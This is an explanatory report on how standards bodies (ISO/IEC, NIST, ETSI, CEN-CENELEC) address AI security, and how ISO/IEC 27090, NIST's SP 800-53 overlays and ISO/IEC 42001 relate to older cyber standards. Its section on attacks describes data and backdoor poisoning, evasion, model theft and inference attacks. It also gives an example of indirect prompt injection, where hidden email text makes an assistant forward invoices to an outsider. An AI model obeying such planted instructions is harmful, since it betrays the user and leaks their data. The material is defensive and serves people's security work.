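# Standards Bodies and AI Security: Who Has Published Guidance and How It Relates to Existing Cyber Standards

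## Standards bodies, cyber security standards and attacks on AI systems

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the systems around them from deliberate attack. It is part of cyber security, and much of it consists of measures that would protect any computer system, such as access control, patching and network protection. But some attacks target what a model has learned, and several standards bodies have published or started drafting documents about them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have added a volume of guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, to their information security series. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting a catalogue of security measures that federal agencies already use. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has written a standalone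 baseline, EN 304 223. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards, are drafting prEN 18282 to support the EU's AI Act.

### How a standard comes about

A standards development organisation (SDO) writes and publishes technical standards by an agreed procedure. ISO, IEC, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC are SDOs. NIST is a government agency, though its documents often serve the same purpose. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Because the definition includes guidelines, an International Standard may consist entirely of advice.

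The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom. For each committee, a national body chooses either to participate, which obliges it to vote and contribute, or to observe. A working group of experts writes the first drafts. National bodies appoint most of these experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. The committee then circulates the text for comment, more than once if necessary, until its chair judges that there is consensus. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the committee's leadership decides whether a sustained objection is serious enough to prevent it.

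All national bodies, including observers, then have 12 weeks to vote formally on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. A draft can meet the first condition and still fail the second. For example, if 30 participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour and ten other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour, the draft has the support of 70% of participating members but fails because 11 of the 40 votes, or 27.5%, are negative. If the committee makes technical changes after a successful vote, it must put the text to another vote.

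Developing these standards takes time. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a study for the EU's cyber security agency ENISA, listed ISO/IEC 27090 as a draft at the preparatory stage in March 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026, more than three and a half years later.

Committees can also publish documents that are quicker to produce but carry less authority. A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a text that does not yet have enough support to become an International Standard. It may contain binding provisions and needs only a two-thirds vote of the participating members. A Technical Report needs a simple majority, and ISO/IEC allow it to contain only information, not recommendations.

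In Europe, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO and IEC standards under two standing agreements, and they write their own where they see gaps. Their joint committee JTC 13 handles cyber security and mainly adopts international texts, while JTC 21 handles AI, according to Bezombes and colleagues. A European Standard replaces conflicting national ones. When ETSI adopted EN 304 223, for example, it gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standard. Companies can join ETSI directly, but national standards bodies approve its European Standards, including EN 304 223, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*.

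Agency guidance involves no national vote. NIST publishes a concept paper or a draft, invites comments from anyone, and decides for itself what to change. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026; seven of the nine named authors work at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and two at NIST. A community framework is looser still. In the OWASP AI Exchange, for instance, volunteers from a software security community maintain an open catalogue of threats and measures. Such a group can revise its text in days, but no country has voted for it. (NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, despite the name, is agency guidance.)

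### Requirements, references and conformity

ISO/IEC state that a standards document imposes no obligation by itself, although a law or contract that refers to it can. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity has to meet without deviation. A provision with "should" is a recommendation, a course of action that the committee considers suitable without ruling out others. ISO/IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as the law, and ETSI bans the word from its own provisions.

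Requirements must also be verifiable, so ISO/IEC rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They prefer to set a performance test rather than prescribe a design. In their example, a standard for tables would set a stability test and let the maker choose the number and material of the legs.

A standard's references can be normative or informative. A normative reference is a document that users need in order to apply the standard, because some of its content becomes part of the requirements. An informative reference only helps the reader. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) has no normative references and lists ISO/IEC 27001 as an informative one, so a developer can conform to it without reading ISO/IEC 27001. References are therefore a quick but rough guide to how much a new standard depends on an older one.

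Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets a standard. A supplier can check its own work, a customer can check a supplier, or an independent body can do the check and issue a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* also includes inspection and testing, usually in a laboratory, and says that ISO does not certify anyone itself. Companies buy certificates from outside certification bodies.

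### The established cyber standards

The basic unit in most of these documents is the control, a technical or organisational measure that reduces a security risk. Examples include a lock on a server room and a rule that two people must approve a payment. ISO/IEC 27002 defines a control slightly more broadly, according to the law firm Michalsons, as "a measure that modifies or maintains risk".

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard. It covers how an organisation continually finds its information security risks, decides what to do about them, and checks that those decisions work. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10 (ISO/IEC, 2022), which are the "shall" clauses, as PECB's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Transition* explains. An annex lists controls, and each organisation selects from them according to its own risks. The current edition dates from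 25 October 2022, and organisations with certificates to the 2013 edition had until 31 October 2025 to move, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. A certificate is evidence that a risk process is running within a stated scope. It is much weaker evidence about any particular product, and a company's chatbot may be outside that scope.

ISO/IEC 27002, the companion volume, gives guidance on how to put controls into practice. ISO27001security, a specialist website, counts 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. They are generic by design and range from access control and threat intelligence to clear desks and the disposal of old equipment.

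NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a far larger catalogue, with more than a thousand controls and enhancements in 20 families. Federal agencies have to use it. They start from a baseline set of controls for a low-, moderate- or high-impact system and then adjust it. An overlay is a ready-made version of such an adjusted set, with controls selected, modified and explained for one kind of system. *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (Waters, 2025) describes NIST's AI overlays as an adaptation of this federal standard.

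The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, published in February 2024, works at a higher level. It lists outcomes, such as an up-to-date inventory of an organisation's hardware, without prescribing how to achieve them. It groups these outcomes under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), each divided into categories and subcategories. The Technical Specification ISO/IEC TS 27103 (ISO/IEC, 2026) uses the same functions except "govern" and maps them to ISO and IEC standards. NIST is also writing a profile for AI. A profile selects and ranks a framework's outcomes for one purpose or sector.

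Secure software development practices cover how a product is made, and NIST collects them in Special Publication 800-218. The practices call for developers to protect source code from tampering, review and test it before release, and respond to reported vulnerabilities by finding the root cause as well as fixing the immediate fault. In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, SP 800-218A. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that mapping these practices to the SP 800-53 controls would help AI developers build on what their organisations already do.

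### The main attacks on AI systems

Attackers can interfere with a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, they corrupt the data it learns from so that it misbehaves. For example, spammers who open thousands of mail accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam" are poisoning the filter that learns from those reports. In model poisoning, attackers tamper with the model itself. A company might download a free image classifier that works well except on pictures containing a certain mark, because someone altered it before putting it online.

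In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that the model will get wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker might put a few stickers on a stop sign so that a car's camera system reads it as a speed limit sign. ETSI uses the broader term "adversarial attack" for specially crafted inputs that cause errors or unintended outcomes, and counts data poisoning as one type. Poisoning is worth distinguishing from evasion because it happens while the model is learning rather than while it is in use.

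Other attackers want information. Model theft means copying a model against its owner's wishes. A thief may take the file of learned parameters from a server, or imitate the model without breaking in. For example, a rival of a paid translation service can send it millions of sentences and train its own model on the translations. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about its training data. An attacker might probe the face recognition system on an office door until they can reconstruct an employee's face. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from an addiction clinic, confirming that a person's record was included reveals that they were a patient there.

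Prompt injection is an attack on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. In direct prompt injection, users type the hostile instruction themselves, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its intended use. For example, an email might contain a line in white text about forwarding the latest invoices to an outside address. When the user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the assistant forwards the invoices, even though the user has made no mistake and may never see the line.

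The vocabulary is not yet settled across the documents. The introduction to ETSI's standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but the standard's list of defined terms omits it, along with model theft and membership inference.

### Why these attacks strain the older standards

There is a good case that existing cyber security standards need only small additions to cover AI. Bezombes and colleagues argue that AI is in essence software, so software security measures carry over, and that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some of the risks once organisations have specific guidance on applying them to AI. For example, ordinary access control is the remedy for the theft of a model file from a badly protected server. ISO's summary of ISO/IEC 27090, reproduced in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, likewise describes established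 cyber security practices as essential.

The argument is harder to make for repair. When a researcher reports a conventional vulnerability, the developer finds and corrects the faulty code, tests the correction and releases a patch. SP 800-53 covers this sequence in its flaw remediation control. In the case of the poisoned spam filter, the code is correct. The fault lies in behaviour the model learned, which is spread over many numerical parameters, so there may be no line of code to patch. The developer has to find and remove the bad data, retrain the model and check that the new version has not developed faults elsewhere.

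Bad data is hard to detect. Bezombes and colleagues note that machine learning needs so much data that checking its quality by hand can become impossible, and that existing standards did not seem to cover the traceability of data and AI components. They also note that such systems will always make some wrong predictions, and that it is difficult to know when. A single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of an attack, because it may be an ordinary error.

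Prompt injection causes a different problem with permissions. Access control separates people who may do something from people who may not, but the mail assistant was allowed to read the message, open the invoices and send email, and each step would look legitimate in a log. The attack worked because the model treated part of a stranger's message as an instruction, and a language model receives instructions and other text in the same stream of words. Older controls still limit the damage, since an assistant with no right to send mail cannot forward anything, but they do not stop the model from mistaking other text for instructions.

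Drafting rules add to the difficulty for standards writers because a requirement has to be verifiable. A committee that wants to write "the model shall resist evasion" needs an agreed measure of resistance. In 2023 Bezombes and colleagues listed robustness metrics among the things existing standards seemed to lack, and warned that some of the subject was still research and might not be mature enough to standardise fully. That gives a committee a reason to write "should" instead of "shall", or to require a process rather than a result.

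### The principal documents

By December 2026 the European and international bodies had finished more of their work than NIST had. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) was a Technical Specification in April 2025 and became a full European Standard in December 2025. ISO/IEC (2026) have published ISO/IEC 27090 as an International Standard. NIST's two main projects remain drafts. Both have been renamed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays project is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, and the profile is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*. NIST's earlier documents keep their old titles. The overlays are to cover five uses of AI, and the latest draft text is an annotated outline from January 2026 for one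 of them, predictive AI.

| Body | Document | Type | Date | Status in December 2026 | Older standard it attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | ISO/IEC 27090 | International Standard, guidance | 14 October 2026 | Published | The ISO/IEC 27000 series, including 27001 and 27002 |
| NIST | Control overlays (formerly COSAiS, now COSIS) | Agency guidance, overlays | Concept paper August 2025; outline January 2026 | In development | SP 800-53 |
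| NIST | IR 8596, Cyber AI Profile (now Cyber SI Profile) | Agency guidance, profile | Preliminary draft 16 December 2025 | Draft; NIST is reviewing comments | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 |
| NIST | SP 800-218A | Agency guidance, companion document | July 2024 | Published | SP 800-218 |
| ETSI | TS 104 223 | Technical Specification | April 2025 | Published; EN 304 223 followed it | None: a free-standing baseline |
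| ETSI | EN 304 223 | European Standard | Adopted 8 December 2025 | Published | None normatively; ISO/IEC 27001 is an informative reference |
| CEN and CENELEC | prEN 18282 | Draft European Standard | In preparation | Draft | Attaches to a law, the EU AI Act |

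## ISO and IEC: extending the information security standards to AI

ISO and IEC write their information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, which divides the work among subcommittees. SC 27 covers information security, cyber security and privacy, including the ISO/IEC 27000 series. SC 42 covers AI and wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. SC 27's working group on security controls and services drafted ISO/IEC 27090, which concerns both security and AI. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of how European rules apply to AI agents, attributes the standard to SC 42, but ISO/IEC list it under SC 27.

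Because of this split, ISO/IEC 27090 draws on SC 42's work to describe AI. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, supplies the concepts and terms. Its definitions have to cover every kind of AI, from hand-written rules to neural networks, so some are very broad. It defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", whereas a machine learning engineer would use the word to mean running a trained model on new input. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft standard for the EU's AI Act, repeats that definition and adds a separate entry for the component that runs a trained model.

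ISO/IEC 5338 describes the life cycle of an AI system, from the first idea to retirement, and adapts an older software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. Rob van der Veer, its lead author, argued in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024) that AI teams often skip good software practice. He described systems that data scientists had built in the lab with no test code, poor security and no documentation. His evidence came from a benchmark by his employer, Software Improvement Group. ISO/IEC 5338 keeps most of the older standard's processes and notes what changes for AI. For instance, configuration management has to cover training data and models as well as code, and teams disposing of a system have to consider destroying the data. The standard also adds processes, such as knowledge acquisition and AI data engineering. The life cycle matters for security because different teams can stop different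 attacks. The people who collect training data can act against poisoning, while those who run the live service have to deal with floods of hostile queries.

### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

ISO/IEC 27090 is for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including government bodies and charities. It has three main clauses. Clause 5 covers applying information security to AI systems, clause 6 describes how attackers can compromise them, and clause 7 sets out mitigations and how these interact with the threats and with each other.

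The interactions deserve the space because few measures affect only one attack. Limiting how many queries a customer can send slows down both a rival copying a model and someone probing for records in the training data. Other measures create new problems. If a company keeps every prompt to look for attacks later, it then has to protect a store of customers' private messages.

The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model theft, prompt injection and output injection. In output injection, the harmful content comes out of the model. For example, an attacker might get a shop's chatbot to include code in its reply, which then runs in the reader's browser.

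Each threat gets about a page, which describes the attack, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An entry on the poisoned spam filter would explain how false "not spam" reports corrupt the filter, and then describe the junk mail and fraud that reach users. The operator could watch for bursts of reports from new accounts to detect the attack, and give those accounts less weight to mitigate it. A page is enough to alert a security manager to a risk they had not considered, but it is too short for a full test procedure, so an engineer will probably need the long list of references to research papers and other standards.

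Annex A maps the attacks to life cycle stages and assets, so a team can look up what threatens its training data or what to worry about before deployment. Annex B covers AI versions of conventional attacks. Denial of service, for example, usually means flooding a server with traffic, but van der Veer's slides also list attacks that exhaust a model's resources through use, which may need only a few requests if each one takes heavy computation. Annex C covers federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals might do this to keep patient records on their own premises, but they have to trust each other's contributions, any of which could poison the shared model.

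### Four years of drafting

An ISO project moves through numbered stages. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to pass through them.

| Stage and ISO code | What happens | ISO/IEC 27090 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal (10) | National bodies decide whether to start the project | Work began in 2022 |
| Preparatory (20) | Experts in a working group write a draft | Still at this stage in March 2023 |
| Committee (30) | The subcommittee's members comment on the draft | Comment period closed on 21 March 2024 |
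| Enquiry (40) | All national bodies vote and comment | April to 10 July 2025 |
| Approval (50) | National bodies accept or reject the final text | Final draft registered on 12 March 2026 |
| Publication (60) | ISO and IEC issue the standard | 14 October 2026 |

Genorma's catalogue entry *ISO/IEC CD 27090* (2024) gives the date of the committee stage. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), from the German standards body, and ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), from the Serbian one, cover the enquiry. ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) records the final draft. ISO's rules let a committee skip the approval stage if it makes no technical changes after the enquiry, so the existence of a final draft suggests that SC 27 made technical changes.

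The scope became narrower along the way. The committee draft offered guidance on "threats and failures in" AI systems. By September 2025, ISO27001security was reporting new wording, which the published standard keeps: threats and compromises "specific to" AI systems. A "failure" could be a system going wrong by itself, whereas a "compromise" suggests that somebody attacked it. The words "specific to" leave out the ordinary threats that AI shares with other software. SC 27 also dropped "Guidance for" from the English title, as DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026) shows, though the document is still guidance. (DIN's German title kept both the guidance and the failures.)

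ChatGPT appeared in the year the four-year project began, and by the time the project ended companies were using models as agents that send mail and run code. The committee kept revising its text, and the published standard covers prompt injection. The delay probably did more harm to organisations waiting for guidance than to the standard itself. Van der Veer's slides listed direct and indirect prompt injection in February 2024, more than two and a half years before publication. Organisations that needed guidance sooner could use the free OWASP AI Exchange, which by OWASP's own count contributed 70 pages to the project. The enquiry draft ran to only 46, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). CEN/CENELEC adapted their definition of data poisoning from that draft rather than waiting for the published standard.

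The standard will also become outdated. National bodies cannot rewrite a text at the approval stage, so its technical content was more or less final by June 2026, when DIN issued the final draft. It has an annex on federated learning but none on AI agents. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* puts the time needed to produce one at three years or more. It may therefore be a long time before the standard covers a threat that emerged in late 2026.

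### Using ISO/IEC 27090 with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

The guidance fits into work that ISO/IEC 27001 already requires of certified organisations. For example, a company that sells a translation service might be certified and worry that a rival will copy its model.

1. The company checks whether the scope of its management system includes the translation service. If the certificate covers only the billing department, the company has to widen the scope before anything it does about the model will count.
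2. It identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27090 helps by linking attacks to assets. Here the risks are theft of the model file and imitation of the model through its translations.
3. It estimates how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, and it makes a manager answerable for each risk. The discussion of consequences in ISO/IEC 27090 helps with the damage. Likelihood is harder, since the company may have no record of past attempts.
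4. It decides how to treat each risk. It could accept the risk, withdraw the service, pass some of the loss to an insurer, or add controls. Against copying, it chooses a cap on queries and monitoring for unusual patterns of use, which van der Veer's slides class as conventional controls adapted to AI.
5. It compares its choices with the controls in the annex to ISO/IEC 27001, to make sure it has missed nothing. The annex includes monitoring for anomalous behaviour but no limit on queries to a model. The company can add the limit as a control of its own, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets organisations take controls from any source.
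6. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability and writes a plan for putting the controls in place. The manager answerable for the risk approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.
7. It repeats the assessment at planned intervals and after significant changes, such as the release of a new model.

The Statement of Applicability lists every control the organisation considers necessary, with the reason for it and whether it is in place. It must also justify leaving out any control in the annex. A customer who wants to know what a certificate means for an AI product should ask to see this document, because the certificate is unlikely to mention query limits. The option of withdrawing a service in step 4 also deserves serious consideration. According to ISO27001security's *AI security standard at FDIS*, whether to use AI in the first place is at least as important as the technical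 controls.

Organizations cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 27090, because it offers guidance and sets no requirements. If the translation company ignores the page on model theft, its auditor cannot fault it for departing from ISO/IEC 27090, but could still find that it overlooked an obvious risk and so did not meet ISO/IEC 27001. A customer therefore has only the supplier's word that it follows ISO/IEC 27090, unless the customer checks.

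According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, following the guidance also brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Regulators will therefore not treat following it as proof that a product meets the legal requirements. The paper also found no published mapping between ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and ETSI's EN 304 223, so a company that wants to use all three has to work out the overlaps itself.

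### Accidents and insiders

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 27090 is that it deals almost entirely with deliberate attacks. ISO27001security points to the first words of clause 5, "Attacks on AI systems can occur throughout the AI system life cycle", and objects that the standard has too little on design flaws, bugs, power failures, insiders, and harm to anyone other than the organisation that owns the system. In comments on the drafts, ISO27001security also questioned the emphasis on detecting threats, since many ordinary controls, such as a locked server room, work whether or not anyone notices the attack.

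Insiders are a serious risk because an employee who can edit a spam filter's training data can poison it without thousands of fake mail accounts, and a defence that looks for suspicious outsiders will miss that employee. Accidents can do similar damage, such as when a faulty import script swaps the labels on a batch of messages.

The case for a narrow scope is that other standards already cover generic risks. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess risks to its information whatever their cause, and ISO/IEC 27002 has controls on screening staff, separating duties and keeping backups. If SC 27 had repeated them in ISO/IEC 27090, it would have had to keep two versions consistent. The 2023 study for ENISA took a similar view, but cautioned that the right measures depend on an analysis of the particular system. A longer list of generic risks would not replace that analysis. Even ISO27001security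 concedes that it is extremely difficult to standardise anything in a field that changes daily, and a broader scope would presumably have taken longer.

That defence is convincing for an organisation that already runs a management system under ISO/IEC 27001. It is much less convincing for a small developer who buys only ISO/IEC 27090 and assumes it lists every threat. It is also weaker for accidents in training than for power cuts. The developer with the faulty import script would need traceable data to find the mislabelled messages, and Bezombes and colleagues noted data traceability as a gap.

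### ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy

SC 27 is also writing a privacy companion, ISO/IEC 27091, in a different working group. The project began on 3 February 2023, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27091* (2025), and the German enquiry ran until 25 February 2026. The final draft was ready for formal approval on 13 July 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27091* (2026). ISO and IEC had not published the standard by mid-October.

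Like ISO/IEC 27090, the new document will be guidance for organisations that develop or use AI. ISO lists the enquiry draft at 31 pages. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27091*, the draft sets out a process for analysing privacy risks, then discusses attacks on models and privacy engineering over the life cycle. Several of the attacks also appear in ISO/IEC 27090, including membership inference, model inversion and poisoning. But the privacy draft counts insiders among its threats, so the same committee has not ruled them out of scope in every document. Its suggested controls include limiting access, filtering inputs and outputs, and replacing names with pseudonyms.

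ISO27001security calls this draft too narrow as well, and gives the example of people who withdraw consent after a developer has trained a model on their data. Deleting their records from a database is routine, but removing what the model learned from them is much harder, for the same reason that a poisoned model is hard to repair.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and organisations can seek certification under it for the way they manage AI. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it is a management system standard. Clauses 4 to 10 have the same headings in both: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Both require a risk assessment, a choice of controls and a Statement of Applicability. A company certified under one can therefore extend its internal audits and management reviews to cover the other.

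ISO/IEC 27001 concerns an organisation's information, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers the wider effects of AI and requires an assessment of what a system could do to individuals, groups and society. A bank, for example, has to consider the harm to applicants its lending model wrongly turns down, even if no information leaks and nobody attacks the model. This requirement partly answers the complaint that ISO/IEC 27090 covers only the owner's interests.

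ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls, several of which bear on security. The controls on data acquisition and provenance help against poisoning, because a developer who knows where each batch of data came from is more likely to find and remove a bad one. Verification and validation can include tests with hostile inputs. Monitoring and event logs give investigators evidence after an attack, and the control on suppliers applies to a company that downloads a model somebody else trained. But these controls are general, and an organisation could keep thorough records of its data and test its model for accuracy without ever testing it with hostile inputs. For specific defences it still needs ISO/IEC 27001 and guidance such as ISO/IEC 27090.

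A certificate depends on the auditor's competence, and auditing AI management is new work. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties it addresses. An auditor who covers all of these will not necessarily be an expert in attacks on models.

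Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The Indian board's form, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), prints the extra requirements from ISO/IEC 42006 in red, and a certifier has to fill in a column of the checklist before the board's assessors complete the rest. UKAS, the British accreditation body, also sends assessors to watch certifiers at work. In 2025 it had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more in progress. By March 2026 BSI had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies, and it described global demand for such certificates as growing rapidly, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells them (BSI, 2026).

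ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certifiers, was published about 19 months after the standard they certify against. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of it to accredit its first certifier and then began moving that certifier to the final text, according to IAF (2025), the international association of accreditation bodies. A buyer with an early certificate should therefore check who issued it and whether the issuer was accredited at the time.

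Even a sound ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, is evidence about a process. It does not show that a given model can withstand evasion or that its training data is clean, because the standard sets no pass mark for either. The Canadian pilot ran into this limit. According to IAF, a key lesson was that the standard is "intentionally general" and, where risks are higher, should be combined with schemes for particular sectors or uses. These schemes would add criteria that an auditor can test and rules for choosing samples, as food safety programmes already do.

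## NIST: adapting existing security controls to AI

ISO/IEC 27090 describes attacks and leaves each organisation to work out which of its existing controls apply. NIST is trying to do more of that work itself through its overlays, which explain what individual controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue mean for an AI system. The overlays draw on several other NIST documents, including a taxonomy of attacks and a guide to secure development.

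### How an overlay works

Each control in SP 800-53 has a control statement that sets out what the organisation must do. The statement often leaves blanks, called parameters, for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to run a scan. A discussion explains the control without adding requirements. Optional enhancements, numbered in brackets, strengthen the control. For example, SC-7 covers boundary protection, and its tenth enhancement, SC-7(10), deals with information leaving the system.

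An overlay can alter any of these parts. NIST (2026) describes the four-step method in its annotated outline for a workshop on 14 January.

1. NIST takes the attacks in its taxonomy and looks for SP 800-53 controls that would prevent them or limit the damage.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have. It assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact, meaning that a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm, and that the organisation has put the whole moderate baseline in place.
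3. It tailors the controls to one use of AI. It can fill in a parameter, change the control statement, add to the discussion, or suggest related controls and further reading.
4. The organisation adjusts the result to its own system. The overlays are voluntary, and NIST leaves organisations free to borrow as many or as few suggestions as suit them.

The assumption in step 2 is reasonable for a federal agency. A company that has never used SP 800-53 would have to do the long work of putting the baseline in place before it could apply the overlay. The assumption may also be too lenient for some systems. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* repeats another NIST draft's example of power grids that use AI to balance loads. Such grids could well need the stricter high-impact baseline. NIST asked reviewers about the assumption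 and intends to revisit it.

### Three controls from the predictive AI outline

Predictive AI uses past data to forecast or classify. The outline covers two business uses. In one, a model predicts machinery failures from sensor data and orders repairs. In the other, a model does the initial screening of job applicants' CVs. NIST worked through 11 controls as examples and listed 48 more as candidates. Five of the 11 are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six are added to it. The three below use the example of a manufacturer whose model predicts when pumps will fail, and they show how much tailoring can change a control.

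**AC-6 (least privilege)** requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. The draft leaves the control statement unchanged and extends the accompanying discussion to models, data pipelines and AI agents. NIST suggests giving the training pipeline, the live prediction service and the monitoring tool separate identities, and restricting each to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. An intruder who takes over the prediction service then cannot alter the training data. NIST links this control to data poisoning and model poisoning. The control would also limit the damage an insider could do, a threat that ISO/IEC 27090 largely leaves to other standards.

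**RA-5 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning)** requires an organisation to scan its systems for known weaknesses at a frequency it chooses, and again when someone reports a new weakness that might affect them. For the manufacturer's model, NIST specifies scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. It also advises scanning machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, and the model files. Retraining the pump model would therefore trigger a scan, whereas a fixed monthly schedule might leave the new version unchecked for weeks. NIST links this control to two forms of poisoning, but scanners look for known flaws in software. If someone has poisoned the sensor data, the retrained model could pass the scan and still fail to detect the signs of a failing pump.

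**SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration.** The original enhancement requires the organisation to stop information leaving without permission, and to test for this at a frequency it chooses. A conventional test might involve trying to send a confidential file out of the network. The draft extends the control to information that a model leaks through its ordinary answers, as when a rival copies the model by asking it thousands of questions. NIST suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data in the model that makes it easier to extract other data later. It links the control to model theft, the reconstruction of training data, membership inference and property inference, in which the attacker learns a general fact about the training data, such as what share of the pumps came from one supplier. This is a bigger change than the other two, because the manufacturer's existing test would not detect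 this kind of leak. But the draft gives no method for preventing it and does not set a testing frequency.

NIST adds to the discussion of all 11 controls, but it fills in a parameter for only one, RA-5, and doesn't change any of the control statements. Since the discussion only explains the controls, an assessor who checked AC-6 strictly against its control statement would check much the same things as before.

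Some of NIST's links between controls and attacks look provisional. NIST ties an enhancement on denial of service only to model theft, although its taxonomy has an entry for energy-latency attacks, which use up a model's computing resources. Five of the taxonomy's attacks on predictive AI aren't linked to any of the 11 controls, including backdoor poisoning, in which a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. NIST says the list of controls is incomplete, so these gaps are weak evidence against the method, but they do make the outline unsuitable as a checklist.

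### Five uses of AI and no public draft

NIST plans an introductory volume on the method, IR 8605, and four volumes of overlays covering five uses of AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes each use.

| Use | What the overlay is for | Planned volume | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative assistants | Adapting and using models that produce text, images or other content | IR 8605B | Concept paper, August 2025 |
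| Predictive AI | Using and fine-tuning models that forecast or classify | IR 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Single agents | Using a system that plans and acts with limited human supervision | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Multiple agents | Using several such systems that work together | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| AI developers | Securing the data, models and other products of AI development | IR 8605C | Concept paper, August 2025 |

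None of the five overlays had reached public draft when NIST updated the project's page on 20 October 2026. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to between April and June 2026. In May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, said that the predictive AI overlay would arrive in the summer and the one for agents by early autumn (Washington Technology, *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, 2026). NIST still planned to finish the series by 2027. Pillitteri also acknowledged that NIST's standards cannot keep up with how quickly AI is changing.

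In the same update, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with the executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The project still covers the same five uses, so NIST's term "super intelligence" now includes models that predict pump failures. Readers have to search under both names. "SI" also has an older meaning in SP 800-53, where it is the prefix for controls on system and information integrity. SI-4, for example, is a control on monitoring any computer system.

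### The profile, the risk framework and secure development

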